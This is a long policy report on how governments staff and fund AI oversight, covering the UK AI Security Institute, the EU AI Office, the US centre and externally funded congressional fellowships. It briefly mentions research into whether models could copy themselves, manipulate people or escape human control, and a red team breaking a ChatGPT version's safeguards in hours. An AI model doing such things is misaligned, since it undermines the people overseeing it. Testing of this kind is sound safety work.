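The founders of the AI Security Institute (AISI) placed it inside the science department but modelled it on a startup, with teams for different risks. Some teams measure how much a model could help with a cyber attack, or how well its safeguards hold. Others study whether a model could copy itself, manipulate people or escape human control. A Strategic Awareness team tracks where the technology is heading. In a 2025 advertisement for that team's research lead, AISI said the person would work with colleagues who specialise in explaining findings to decision-makers. AISI therefore doesn't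 need to find one person who excels at both research and explaining it.

AISI's leaders come from government and from the companies it tests. In mid-2026 the interim director was Adam Beaumont, a former chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ. The chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had led the governance team at OpenAI and was also the prime minister's AI adviser. Her second job gave AISI a route to the prime minister outside the department's hierarchy, but that route depended on one person holding both posts.

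The New York Times report in The Indian Express puts AISI's staff at roughly 100 employees, while the AI Security Institute's *About* page reports more than 100 technical staff and lists policy, operations and strategy teams separately. The two figures are consistent if the newspaper counted only technical staff, in which case the whole workforce is well over 100. A fair comparison with a foreign institute requires figures that cover the same group of staff.

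AISI has £66 million for each financial year. It also has access to more than £15 million for grants to outside researchers and priority access to the government's supercomputers. The larger sums in press reports presumably cover several years. Mint reports £240 million from the government in 2025, which would last a little over three and a half years at £66 million a year, and the New York Times reports £360 million in all.

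On 24 October 2026 the British government promised AISI an additional £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Two days earlier, governments and companies around the world had taken websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. If the government spreads the £120 million over three years, AISI's annual budget will rise by about 60%.

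AISI will have to compete for staff with new British bodies that want similar people. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the same Budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) also includes a £165 million biosecurity programme. Finding the researchers will take much longer than approving the money.

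### Hiring through an exception

AI companies normally take one week to get a recruit from application to first day, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The Commission regulates civil service hiring, which normally requires fair and open competition. A department that has to advertise a post, sift applications and convene a panel can't do so in a week.

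Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act allows the Commission to exempt an appointment from open competition if the needs of the civil service justify it, or if the appointment lets someone take part in a government employment scheme. AISI approached the Commission in 2024. AISI's parent department argued that the team had to start quickly to meet an urgent goal, and that government did not have the necessary AI skills.

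An exemption creates a risk that managers will hire their friends. AISI therefore put candidates through several technical and behavioural interviews, and the Commission devised a pilot called "class approvals". The Commission sets conditions in advance for a type of role and how AISI fills it, including the interviews. AISI can then recruit a small number of people within those limits. It reports on the appointments, and the Commission checks that it met the conditions.

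The Commission started with a small allowance and raised it as AISI's reporting improved. It has since offered the same arrangement to other organisations. A new institute elsewhere could start small in the same way, even under different laws, because its regulator would only have to trust a small experiment before considering a large one.

The arrangement has limits. The Commission describes exceptions as a way to get specialist skills for a fixed period, so they suit a researcher on a two-year break from industry better than someone who wants a career in government. The Commission publishes only the exceptions it approves at Pay Band 2 (director level) and above, so the public list presumably leaves out most researchers. Even if interviews show that a recruit is competent, AISI may not have looked widely enough, because people outside the AI safety community may never have heard about the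 job.

The Commission and Leung both call the pilot a success, and both were involved in it. Neither gives the average time from application to first day before and after the change, which would be the simplest test. The process still takes most candidates longer than a working week, so a company that moves faster can still make the first offer. According to the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page, applicants for technical roles submit a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills assessments, and then have two to four interviews, including one with the leadership.

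### What the pay is worth

AISI pays its technical staff a base salary and a technical allowance, which arrives in the same payslip and which they can spend as they like. Its 2025 advertisement offered £145,000 at the highest of five levels, with a base salary of £68,770 and an allowance of £76,230. In the 2026 figures, from AISI's *Expression of Interest*, the total is unchanged, but the base salary has risen to £74,605 and the allowance has fallen to £70,395.

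The base salary rose by 8.5%, or £5,835, but AISI cut the allowance by the same amount. Total pay did not change at any of the five levels, so it lost value to inflation.

The split still affects pensions, because AISI pays its 28.97% employer contribution on the base salary only. At the highest level that contribution is £21,613 a year, compared with £42,007 if AISI paid it on the full £145,000. Pay and pension together are therefore worth about £166,600, or around $224,000 at the exchange rate the New York Times used.

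In September 2025, software engineers at OpenAI started on about $238,000 and could earn up to $1.34 million, while the range at Meta was $212,000 to $3.7 million, according to data from the salary-tracking site Levels cited in Fudzilla's *UK's AI 'hit squad' can't hire enough staff* (2025). Even with the pension, AISI's best-paid researchers below the senior leadership get less than a new engineer at OpenAI. Many of the company jobs are in California, but the high cost of living there hardly explains a roughly sixfold gap at the top.

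Fairness within the civil service is a more likely reason for the pay ceiling than the institute's budget. If AISI had 100 technical staff and paid them all the maximum, their salaries and pensions would cost about £16.7 million before payroll taxes, only a quarter of its annual budget. But the median civil servant earned £35,680 in 2024–25, so a researcher on £145,000 already earns about four times as much, and may earn more than the manager who signs off the work.

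AISI has to attract people with something other than money. Geoffrey Irving led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before he took a government job in April 2024. In *Why I joined AISI*, he explains that safety research was advancing too slowly compared with AI, and that governments could help companies coordinate when market pressure pushed them to hurry. He thought he could have more influence at AISI than in a company's safety team, because few senior researchers worked close to policy. He also found the move a relief, since safety work inside a company also speeds up AI.

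People who join with that kind of motive may still leave. By late 2026, AISI's careers page listed Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as its former research director. Two departures are too few to show a retention problem, but they do show that an institute which relies on short "tours of duty" needs somebody ready to take over the work, and records good enough for them to use.

### A government AI unit that could not fill its posts

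The same department is responsible for the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), which builds AI tools for the civil service and also dates from November 2023. Fudzilla, citing the Financial Times, reports that i.AI spent £5 million of its £12 million allocation in the year to March 2025. Ministers had promised 70 staff, but i.AI had 46 in June 2025.

In reply to a freedom of information request, the department attributed the underspending mainly to recruitment delays. It later said it did not recognise the claims about hiring problems, and that finding the best people takes time. Recently advertised posts had drawn nearly 250 applications, so a shortage of applicants doesn't seem to have been the cause.

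The average salary at i.AI was £67,300, almost double the civil service median but close to the bottom of AISI's technical scale. AISI also had class approvals and offered researchers early access to models that few people outside the companies could use, so the comparison can't show how much each of these advantages contributed to AISI succeeding where i.AI failed. It does show that a government can set money aside for AI experts and then fail to spend it, so a minister should ask for the number of people in post as well as the budget.

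### Clearance, residence and promotion

AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who chose AISI over a technology job in San Francisco, leads one of its red teams. Non-technical staff must meet the ordinary civil service nationality rules, for example through Commonwealth citizenship or the right to settle in Britain.

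National security vetting is a bigger obstacle. The two lower levels of clearance, the Counter Terrorism Check and Security Check, usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain. Developed Vetting, the highest of the three, usually requires ten. Requirements vary by job, and some jobs need no vetting, but the 2025 advertisement for a research lead asked for Security Check clearance and a willingness to undergo Developed Vetting.

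Peter Wallich, a former AISI adviser, says in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that long clearance processes can keep experts without a history of British residence from sharing their knowledge in classified settings. A researcher who arrives from California may be able to test a model on the first day but have to wait two years to discuss the result with intelligence officials. AISI can reduce the harm by pairing uncleared researchers with cleared colleagues and by keeping as much of the work as possible unclassified.

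Wallich also thinks that some well-meant hiring practices make it harder to recruit skilled specialists. Name-blind recruitment, in which assessors don't see who the candidate is, protects against prejudice. But in a field with a few hundred specialists, it may also hide the software or papers that prove a candidate's skill. Standardised panels can also miss that skill if nobody on the panel can judge the technical answers.

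Rigid promotion structures also frustrate staff, he says. AISI's pay scale may be one reason. Moving from level six to level seven adds £10,000 to £20,000 to a researcher's total pay but doesn't increase base salary or pension. Level seven is the highest level for researchers, so to get another rise they need one of the few senior leadership posts or a job elsewhere.

### How the institute gets models

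AISI cannot compel companies to share their models, so it relies on voluntary agreements. It passes the weaknesses it finds to the developer, which tries to fix them and reports back. Davies's team took about six hours to break the safeguards on a new version of ChatGPT. He said companies strengthen their systems by working with AISI.

The developer gets skilled testing, which it can cite in a system card, the document that describes a new model's abilities and risks. AISI gets an early look at upcoming models. The arrangement can be quick, as it was with Mythos Preview in April, when nobody had to draft or contest a legal demand.

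AISI also claims privileged access to companies' "development approaches", although the New York Times reported that its researchers do not learn how companies train the leading models. Both may be true if companies describe their safety methods but withhold the details of training. In that case, AISI can tell whether safeguards failed but may struggle to explain the failure.

An institute that depends on developers' goodwill cannot control when it receives models. A developer can supply a model a week before release, when a serious finding would be expensive to act on, supply an early version and then release a stronger one, or refuse access altogether. If only careful companies cooperate, the institute will know most about the models that least need testing. Reports in September 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic might withhold new models showed that even AISI could not count on its access.

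Analysts who rely on developers' goodwill may also be less willing to publish harsh reports, because a developer could deny them access to its next model. AISI has reported major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it has tested, which is some evidence against this worry. But it shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies, so outsiders cannot check whether it publishes its most damaging results.

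Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab will also rely on developers, in its case for credits to use their models. AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have committed £200 million in credits, and the government is putting in £100 million, according to TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million*. The credits probably cost the companies much less than their list price. They also give the lab's scientists a reason to build their methods around those companies' products, and the companies will have some leverage when the credits run out.

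In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to accept embedded evaluators, outside experts who would work inside the companies. An embedded evaluator could in principle watch a model change during training, compare versions and learn about incidents that the company never publishes. That would fill much of the gap in what AISI knows. Whether it does depends on who chooses and pays the evaluators, which systems they can access, and whether they may warn a government without the company's permission.

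### What the EU can demand

The EU has given its AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, legal powers over developers of general-purpose models. Under the AI Act, the office can require developers to hand over documents, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

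The Commission could enforce these rules only from August 2026, which helps explain why its officials had to negotiate over Mythos Preview in the spring. The Act covers models that a company places on the EU market, so a developer that keeps a model from general release can argue that the Commission has no authority over it yet. Officials may worry most about such models.

The Commission said the office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but that total included lawyers, economists and policy specialists, so it isn't comparable with AISI's 100 technical staff. A legal right to evaluate a model is of little use without people who can design the test, and AISI's testers can do little if a company refuses access. The two approaches would work well together, because a developer has more reason to cooperate early when a refusal could lead to a formal demand, and technical staff who already know the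 models can tell lawyers what to ask for.

### The American centre

AISI's counterpart in the United States is part of the Commerce Department. For most of 2026 it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence".

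The centre received $10 million in the 2026 financial year, the same as in each of the previous two, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its funding at about $15 million, which includes half of a $10 million loan that the centre is spending over two years. AISI has almost six times that $15 million and more than three times the centre's staff. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds work on AI safety, but Transformer's budget figure is consistent with FedScoop's.

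The centre's small staff includes some of the strongest technical people in Washington, among them Paul Christiano, who once led work on model alignment at OpenAI, but they have had little influence. When the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, the centre had apparently tested them only days before they went offline. Transformer found that the tests had little effect on the decision, which came out of an argument among White House aides, cabinet members and business leaders. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by AISI and none found by the American centre.

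Its leadership has also been unstable. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials acted after realising where he had worked. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months, and Arvind Raman, who runs the centre's parent agency, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Barring former company researchers from leading such a body excludes many of the people best able to do so. If a government does hire them, it needs conflict-of-interest rules that a new director can satisfy before starting.

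In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. By November the centre still had no permanent head, and officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials quoted in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Critics fear that political appointees will alter or bury findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. Its staff were far from the decision on Mythos. But if they cannot publish, nobody outside government can tell whether the president's aides are reporting their findings accurately.

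Congress may give the centre a firmer base by establishing it in law. The House science committee unanimously advanced a bill to do this in June, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. The bill would provide $20 million a year, although its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million. It would also require a study of whether to move the centre out of its parent agency, which mainly sets technical standards.

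The bill would make it harder for a future administration to abolish the centre, and a more secure institution might attract more recruits. It would not require developers to supply their models. Like the bill to revive OTA, it will lapse in early January unless it passes before then.

### The Super Intelligence Force

| | UK institute | US centre | EU AI Office | Super Intelligence Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
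| **Staff** | More than 100 technical staff, plus other teams | Under a third of the UK institute's | More than 125 in 2025, including lawyers and economists | Senior officials who have other jobs |
| **Money** | £66m a year, with £120m more promised | $10m a year, or about $15m with a loan | Part of the Commission's budget | Undisclosed at launch |
| **Power over developers** | None | None | Can demand documents, evaluate models and seek fines | None announced |
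| **Stability** | Long-term funding, but an interim director in mid-2026 | Two directors gone in 2026, no permanent head | Rests on EU law | Has 120 days to report |

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a committee of senior officials, on 4 October 2026, CBS News reported. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include the vice president and the defense secretary, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Scott Kupor, one of its three vice chairs, runs the federal personnel office. He may matter most for technical expertise, because his office could make it easier for agencies to hire AI researchers.

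The group adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days to report (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*), so its report is due around 12 February 2027. The group has asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a successor to the committee that Nixon abolished, to assess the risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. The council can summarise what scientists know, but it will have to rely on the companies or the small centre at Commerce for new test results.

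The charter also includes the question of whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards. Such a duty would give officials information that AISI now gets only if a company chooses to share it. Congress would have to create the duty, and Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI. Democrats such as Representative Lori Trahan have criticised the group for lacking a lasting strategy authorised by Congress.

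Clayton has pointed to banking as a model because the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission worked out ways of managing risk together with the industry. But Federal Reserve examiners can require a bank to open its books, and bankers know this when they discuss risk with them. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, nothing the White House had released at the launch gave Clayton's group a similar power, or any role in enforcing the voluntary safety accord that six technology companies signed in September.

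Under that accord, the companies will police themselves through internal teams and external auditors. They have promised to have these in place by the end of 2026, as iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reported after their representatives met American officials. They also want an independent committee to begin reviewing compliance by 31 January 2027. If both timetables hold, Clayton's group will have less than two weeks to learn from the committee before the group's report is due.

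## Placing externally funded experts in government offices

The officials on Clayton's committee have other jobs, and the legislators who write AI bills have small staffs that cover dozens of subjects. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, describes the result in Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*: congressional aides come to him because their boss wants to do something on AI and has given them no other direction. An office like that can take a fellow whose salary an outside body pays, which gives it an expert it could not afford, but somebody else decides which experts are on offer.

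Three American schemes place externally funded experts in government offices on a large enough scale to compare: the Horizon Fellowship, TechCongress, and the Science and Technology Policy Fellowships of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS).

### From application to the end of the term

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit, recruits experts in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reproduces its call for the 2027 cohort. Horizon looks for knowledge of a technology and does not require policy experience. It selects candidates through written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test. Candidates had to apply by 30 August 2026, and Horizon planned to make most offers by the end of November.

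From January to March the new fellows train online and part-time so they can keep their current jobs. They mainly learn how the federal government works and how to write for it. In April and May they look for a host office. Each fellow decides which offices to approach, Horizon makes introductions and helps the fellow prepare for interviews, and the office decides whether to make an offer. Most fellows start in the summer. Horizon pays them from then on, while the host office supervises and directs all their work. A fellow serves for 12 months and may get a second term. Junior fellows, who typically have less than three years' experience, serve for six months and can go only to think tanks.

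Someone who applied in August 2026 will therefore start work nine months to a year later. An office that faces an emergency like the one over Mythos Preview can't wait for the yearly cohort. Horizon also runs an AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which sends people with government or policy experience to executive agencies as soon as possible.

TechCongress works only with Congress, and its fellows start before they are placed in an office. In January 2026, 16 new fellows had three weeks of orientation as they began to explore where they might work. Senior fellows need at least eight years of work or postgraduate study. They serve from January to December and can stay another month to write about the experience and look for a job. Fellows draft legislation and prepare hearings and investigations, according to America's Future (2026), and they must be US citizens.

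AAAS has run its fellowships since 1973. AAAS's *2025 STPF fellowship template media release* (2026) describes them as a one-year educational opportunity for scientists with doctorates and highly experienced engineers with master's degrees. Fellows work in all three branches of government. For 2026–27, AAAS planned a group of AI fellows for the legislative branch and also opened places in think tanks, non-profits and private companies, according to Vanderbilt University's *STPF Application Is Now Open* (2025).

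When the term ends, a fellow can renew it if the scheme allows, take a permanent job with the host, find another policy job, or return to research or industry. Rahul Hebbar spent 2025 as a TechCongress fellow with the majority staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which then hired him to work on export controls and technology standards. TechCongress hopes for this outcome, because an office that has seen what a technologist can do may create a permanent post for one. If the office has no vacancy or no money, the fellow leaves and the next one has to learn the office's work from scratch.

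### What a fellow costs

Under its 2027 terms, Horizon gives a fellow $130,000 in salary, $17,000 in place of benefits, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 for moving to Washington. The first year costs up to $153,000, or $150,000 for someone who already lives there. A second year on the same terms brings the total to as much as $303,000. These sums exclude the cost of recruitment, training and Horizon's own staff. Senior fellows, a level Horizon has just added for people with about 12 years' experience or more, earn at least $190,000.

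Horizon has raised its pay quickly. A year earlier it offered fellows $113,000 plus $15,000 towards health care, according to Opportunity Desk (2025). That was already about 17% more than the 2026 senior stipend of $96,720 listed in TechCongress' *Apply to Our Fellowship Programs*. AAAS pays between $89,000 and $116,000 and reimburses health insurance, according to TheShareWay's *Science & Technology Policy Fellowship*.

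Higher pay should attract better candidates, but it may make them harder for a congressional office to keep. *Insidious and Totally Legal Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), found that most fellows earned far less than permanent staff. But a Horizon fellow on $130,000 may well earn more than the office's permanent aides, and so have to take a pay cut to stay on.

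The host office has to find a desk and a supervisor but pays none of the salary, so it never has to decide whether the expert is worth $153,000. Horizon reports that most of its fellows receive several offers. This shows offices want free experts but is weak evidence of how much those offices value them.

### Comparing retention

The placement and retention figures below come from the schemes themselves unless the table gives another source.

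| | Horizon | TechCongress | AAAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cohort** | 27, in an undated entry in Longterm Wiki | 14 in 2025, 16 in 2026 | 26 in the Senate alone in 2017–18, by POGO's count |
| **Yearly pay** | $130,000 for fellows in 2027 | $96,720 for senior fellows in 2026 | $89,000–$116,000, by TheShareWay's listing |
| **Main source of money** | Foundations and individual donors | Philanthropy, including a grant from Horizon | Scientific societies for many congressional fellows, host agencies for most executive ones |
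| **Where fellows go** | Agencies, Congress and think tanks | Congress | All three branches, and now outside government |
| **After the term** | Over 90% in full-time policy or government jobs | 35 of 130 became congressional staff | Aims to supply universities and industry as well as government |

Horizon's cohort size is the least well-supported figure in the table. Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* also reports more than 150 total placements, while Horizon's own call mentions a community of over 100 fellows and alumni.

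Horizon's retention rate is much higher than TechCongress', but the two programmes count different jobs. TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) reports that 35 of its 130 fellows (27%) became full-time congressional staff. In the 2025 group, five of 14 moved into staff jobs. TechCongress' count excludes alumni who take jobs elsewhere in government, such as at the Commerce Department, whereas Horizon counts any full-time job in policy or government, presumably including jobs at think tanks.

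Horizon has also changed its claim about what alumni go on to do. PCDN's *2026 Horizon Fellowship* reproduces the previous year's call, which gave the share of alumni in policy, public service or graduate programmes as 100%. The new call gives a figure of over 90% and leaves out graduate study. The narrower definition may explain at least part of the fall. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile for donors, gives 100% for fellows who completed the programme, which excludes anyone who dropped out.

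Even if an audit confirmed the 90% figure, a donor could not infer from it what the fellowship achieved, because people who spend months applying for a policy fellowship already want to work in policy, and some would have got there without help. Horizon could learn more by following up the finalists it narrowly rejected, and it could publish how many now work in government.

### Two legal bases

Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, and the Washington Examiner, in *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, both attribute these arrangements to the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which they say lets non-profits pay fellows in Congress as well as in federal agencies.

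Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a US federal agency can borrow an employee from a university, a state or local government, or a qualifying non-profit, initially for up to two years. The agency and the lender agree on how to share the salary, and the lender can pay all of it. Federal conflict-of-interest law makes it a crime for borrowed employees to work on matters that would affect their own finances or the lender's.

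The Act is a poor explanation for placements in Congress because its definition of a federal agency does not list committees or the offices of senators and representatives. The definition does cover the executive branch, the courts and several bodies that support Congress, such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office. Fellows in committees and members' offices work under the ethics rules of each chamber.

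In the Senate, fellows who work full-time for more than 90 days must agree in writing to follow its code of conduct, and their supervisors must report who pays them and how much. Stretton explains in *POGO Calls on Congress to Add Safeguards to Congressional Fellowship Programs* that the agreement is due after the 90 days, so a quarter of a one-year fellowship can pass before anyone files it. The House allows outside sponsors if the arrangement gives no "undue advantage to special interests". When Stretton testified during the pandemic, the House kept no records of its fellows.

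### The conflict-of-interest dispute

Critics attacked this kind of funding before Horizon placed its first fellows. In March 2022 Politico reported that Schmidt Futures, the charity of Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, had indirectly paid for staff in the White House science office. Lawyers there had raised ethical concerns because Schmidt had financial interests in the technologies the office dealt with. The Tech Transparency Project, a technology industry watchdog, has also criticised Schmidt's influence on policy.

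Politico reported on Horizon in October 2023, in an article that targeted Open Philanthropy, a foundation that mostly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. (Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving and is Transformer's main funder.) According to Lazzaro, Politico found that the foundation was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. Three senators were working on AI legislation with Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and each had one of these fellows. A fourth fellow, in Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, had come straight from OpenAI.

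The critics in Politico's report feared that the fellows would draw attention to AI's long-term dangers and away from rules that would restrict technology companies now. Stretton objected more broadly, telling the Washington Examiner that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress" and calling this a conflict of interest.

But Horizon says it takes no corporate or government money, according to fundsforNGOs. Its industry links are less direct. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* notes that Open Philanthropy was an early backer of OpenAI. A foundation that once funded an AI laboratory does not necessarily want what AI companies want, and may support rules that would reduce their sales.

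In November 2025 the Washington Examiner focused more on beliefs than on profits. It linked Horizon to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of the movement's members fear catastrophe from AI, and many favour restricting exports of advanced chips to China. The Examiner found that two fellows had worked on export controls, one on the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the other at the Commerce Department bureau that runs them. Both received offers to stay in government. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who hosted a fellow, introduced a bill on chip sales. His office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped to shape it.

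Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, does not screen candidates for ideology, and that hosts alone direct the fellows' work. A person close to the institute told the Examiner that fellows disagree about export controls and effective altruism. Some have published essays against the apocalyptic view of AI. The Examiner counted nine placements with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats.

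The host's control is the strongest part of this defence. A senator can ignore a fellow's memo, and the senator alone votes. But a fellow who is the only aide in the office with an understanding of chips also affects which options the senator hears about, and Horizon chose the candidates the office could pick from. Published dissent by fellows is better evidence than an anonymous friend's account, though a few essays can't show how common the dissent is. The count of nine and six is evidence against party bias, which was not the main complaint. Republicans and Democrats can both want export controls, and Banks worked with the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren on letters about Nvidia's business in China.

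Horizon could select from a narrow circle even if it doesn't ask applicants about ideology. Its co-founder and its senior director for programmes both came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. Jason Matheny, who founded that centre and now runs RAND, once sat on Horizon's advisory board. Horizon's selectors, like JASON's members, may favour people who think as they do. Horizon could test this by having assessors from outside its network score some applications and comparing their scores with those of its own selectors.

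The practical alternative to an outside-funded fellow is often a company briefing. Transformer reports that Meta spent $26 million on lobbying last year and Google $16.5 million, while Anthropic and OpenAI spent $6 million between them. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute considers fellowships broadly positive, especially if they persuade technically skilled people to stay in government. An outside-funded fellow is probably better than no expert at all, provided the legislator knows who the sponsor is and has someone else to ask.

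### When a company pays

AI companies also pay for experts inside government, and it is easier to see what they might gain. In December 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had helped fund AI fellows whom AAAS placed in the Senate. All five companies had an interest in the rules that senators were discussing.

In 2025, Meta gave $1 million for a scheme that brings AI experts into the British government for a year to build open-source tools. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, runs it. At Horizon's 2027 rates, $1 million would pay for six fellows for a year. The experts in the British scheme write software, so they have less chance to influence a law than someone who drafts bills. But Meta had built its AI strategy around models anyone could download, and a department that builds its tools on one company's models may find it expensive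 to switch. The government can limit this risk by requiring each tool to work with models from at least two companies.

Outside researchers on Anthropic's fellowships work on the company's research rather than in a government office, so a conflict of interest arises later, if a fellow joins an agency that has to make a decision about Anthropic. The agency can treat that person like any other former employee of the company and keep them out of decisions about it for a set period.

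Sponsors can gain from a fellow's work without giving instructions. In 2016 the American Nuclear Society paid a fellow, Benjamin Reinke, $60,000 while he worked for the Senate energy committee. POGO's *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows* found that he had worked on an energy bill and its amendments, some of which would have helped the society's members by supporting tests of advanced reactors. The society had lobbied for a related nuclear bill, which became part of the energy bill. POGO did not accuse the society of manipulating the legislation, and the society described its relationship with its fellows as "arms-length". Nobody outside the committee could tell which sections Reinke had worked on.

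### Which safeguards work

Disclosure only helps if people fill in the forms. POGO compared a list of 230 Senate placements through AAAS between 2008 and 2018 with the Senate's records, and found that only 42% of the fellows had filed at least one of the two required forms, and only 30% had filed both. Around 14% of the fellows' reports that the Senate received from April 2016 to July 2018 did not name the source of the income. The forms were kept on paper in a Senate office, so people had to go there to read them.

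Even a completed form may not name the original donor. Some fellows wrote "AAAS" when another organisation had paid them, including one whose money came from IEEE-USA, an engineers' group that recommends policies to benefit its members. Horizon's funding can pass through more organisations before it reaches a fellow. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles tax filings, lists $6.5 million in 2022 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Wealthy donors can give through this foundation without being named in its public filings. Horizon in turn has given $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to AAAS, according to Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. If a donor's money reached a fellow through all of these organisations, the Senate form might name only the last one.

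Schemes can fix much of this without waiting for Congress. When POGO ran a small fellowship in 2018 and 2019, it published each fellow's stipend, length of service and supervising office. Horizon could do the same and also publish the original source of every large donation, but it would probably lose some donors who want to stay anonymous.

Recusal, in which a fellow stays out of work that affects the sponsor, works well when the sponsor's interests are narrow. A fellow paid by Nvidia could work on children's online safety and avoid chip exports. Recusal works badly for Horizon because its largest funder cares about AI policy as a whole, and an AI expert who stayed out of AI policy would be no use to the host office. The Senate rule bars work on issues related to the interests of the "company or industry" that pays the fellow. This wording fits the nuclear society better than a foundation,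 which has convictions about AI but sells nothing. The House bars work that directly or indirectly benefits the sponsor, but it is unclear whether a foundation "benefits" when Congress passes a law it likes.

Stretton answers this difficulty by arguing that fellowships exist to educate the fellow and that Congress should not treat fellows as free labour. If he is right, an office loses little when a fellow works outside their speciality. But Horizon and TechCongress advertise their fellows as technical help that policymakers need, and an office that takes an AI expert usually wants help with AI. For these schemes, a better rule would let fellows work on AI but bar the funder from contacting them about it. POGO limited its own conversations with fellows to pay, personnel matters and administration. Horizon would find that harder because it offers fellows a network of colleagues and alumni,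 through which ideas can spread without anyone giving orders.

Having several funders protects a scheme only if it could survive the loss of the largest. Horizon told the Examiner that it has many donors across the ideological spectrum. But Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give, provided $11.8 million, about 99% of the grant money that Grantable lists for Horizon in 2023. The list may leave out individual donors, and the balance may have changed since. A scheme that wants to show its independence could cap any one donor's share and publish the percentages every year.

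The host can refuse a fellow, end the placement, or give the sensitive work to someone else. These options protect offices that already have technical staff, but a small office with no other expert would have to go without one if it refused a fellow. It may also not know enough to notice when a fellow's advice is one-sided. Most Horizon fellows choose between several offers, so they may turn down the offices that need them most.

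Most of these problems would shrink if the host paid. Executive agencies already pay for most of their AAAS fellows, but then a budget cut can end the placements. Kosar asks why Congress relies on private money for expertise "when the legislative branch can just hire it itself". Paying for the 15 congressional placements in the Examiner's count for a year would cost about $2.3 million on Horizon's 2027 terms, roughly a quarter of 1% of the $860 million for GAO in the Senate's draft budget. Transformer reports that few members want to argue for the money because voters often assume that Congress already has too many staff.

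## Deciding what to teach

Most people who apply to advise governments on AI understand either the technology or how government works, but not both. An engineer from an AI company may never have seen a committee amend a bill, and a legislator's aide may never have run a model evaluation. A course has to teach them what they lack quickly, because the engineer's knowledge of AI goes out of date during the course. RAND, the CIA and the French state all built schools for analysts or officials long before anyone taught AI policy, and they disagreed about how analysts and officials learn.

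### RAND's graduate school

RAND opened a graduate school in 1970. Its students take a doctorate in policy analysis while working on RAND's own projects, first as apprentices and later with more responsibility. Their courses include economics, quantitative and qualitative methods, ethics, and technology and society, according to Pardee RAND, as the school was known until 2025. Students choose their projects, and RAND pays them a stipend for the work. They can also earn a master's degree along the way, which requires two years of courses and 150 days on research teams but no thesis, according to ResearchTweet's *MPhil in Policy Analysis at Pardee RAND Graduate School*.

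Those 150 days come to thirty working weeks, during which a student will probably see a client change the question halfway through, or a senior colleague cut the section that took longest to write. A lecturer can't easily reproduce either experience. But clients need the work too. When the students voted to unionise in 2023, the federal labour board found that they contributed to the research behind RAND's analysis for its clients. A team with a deadline will tend to give a good programmer more programming, so someone at the school has to insist that the programmer also writes the briefing.

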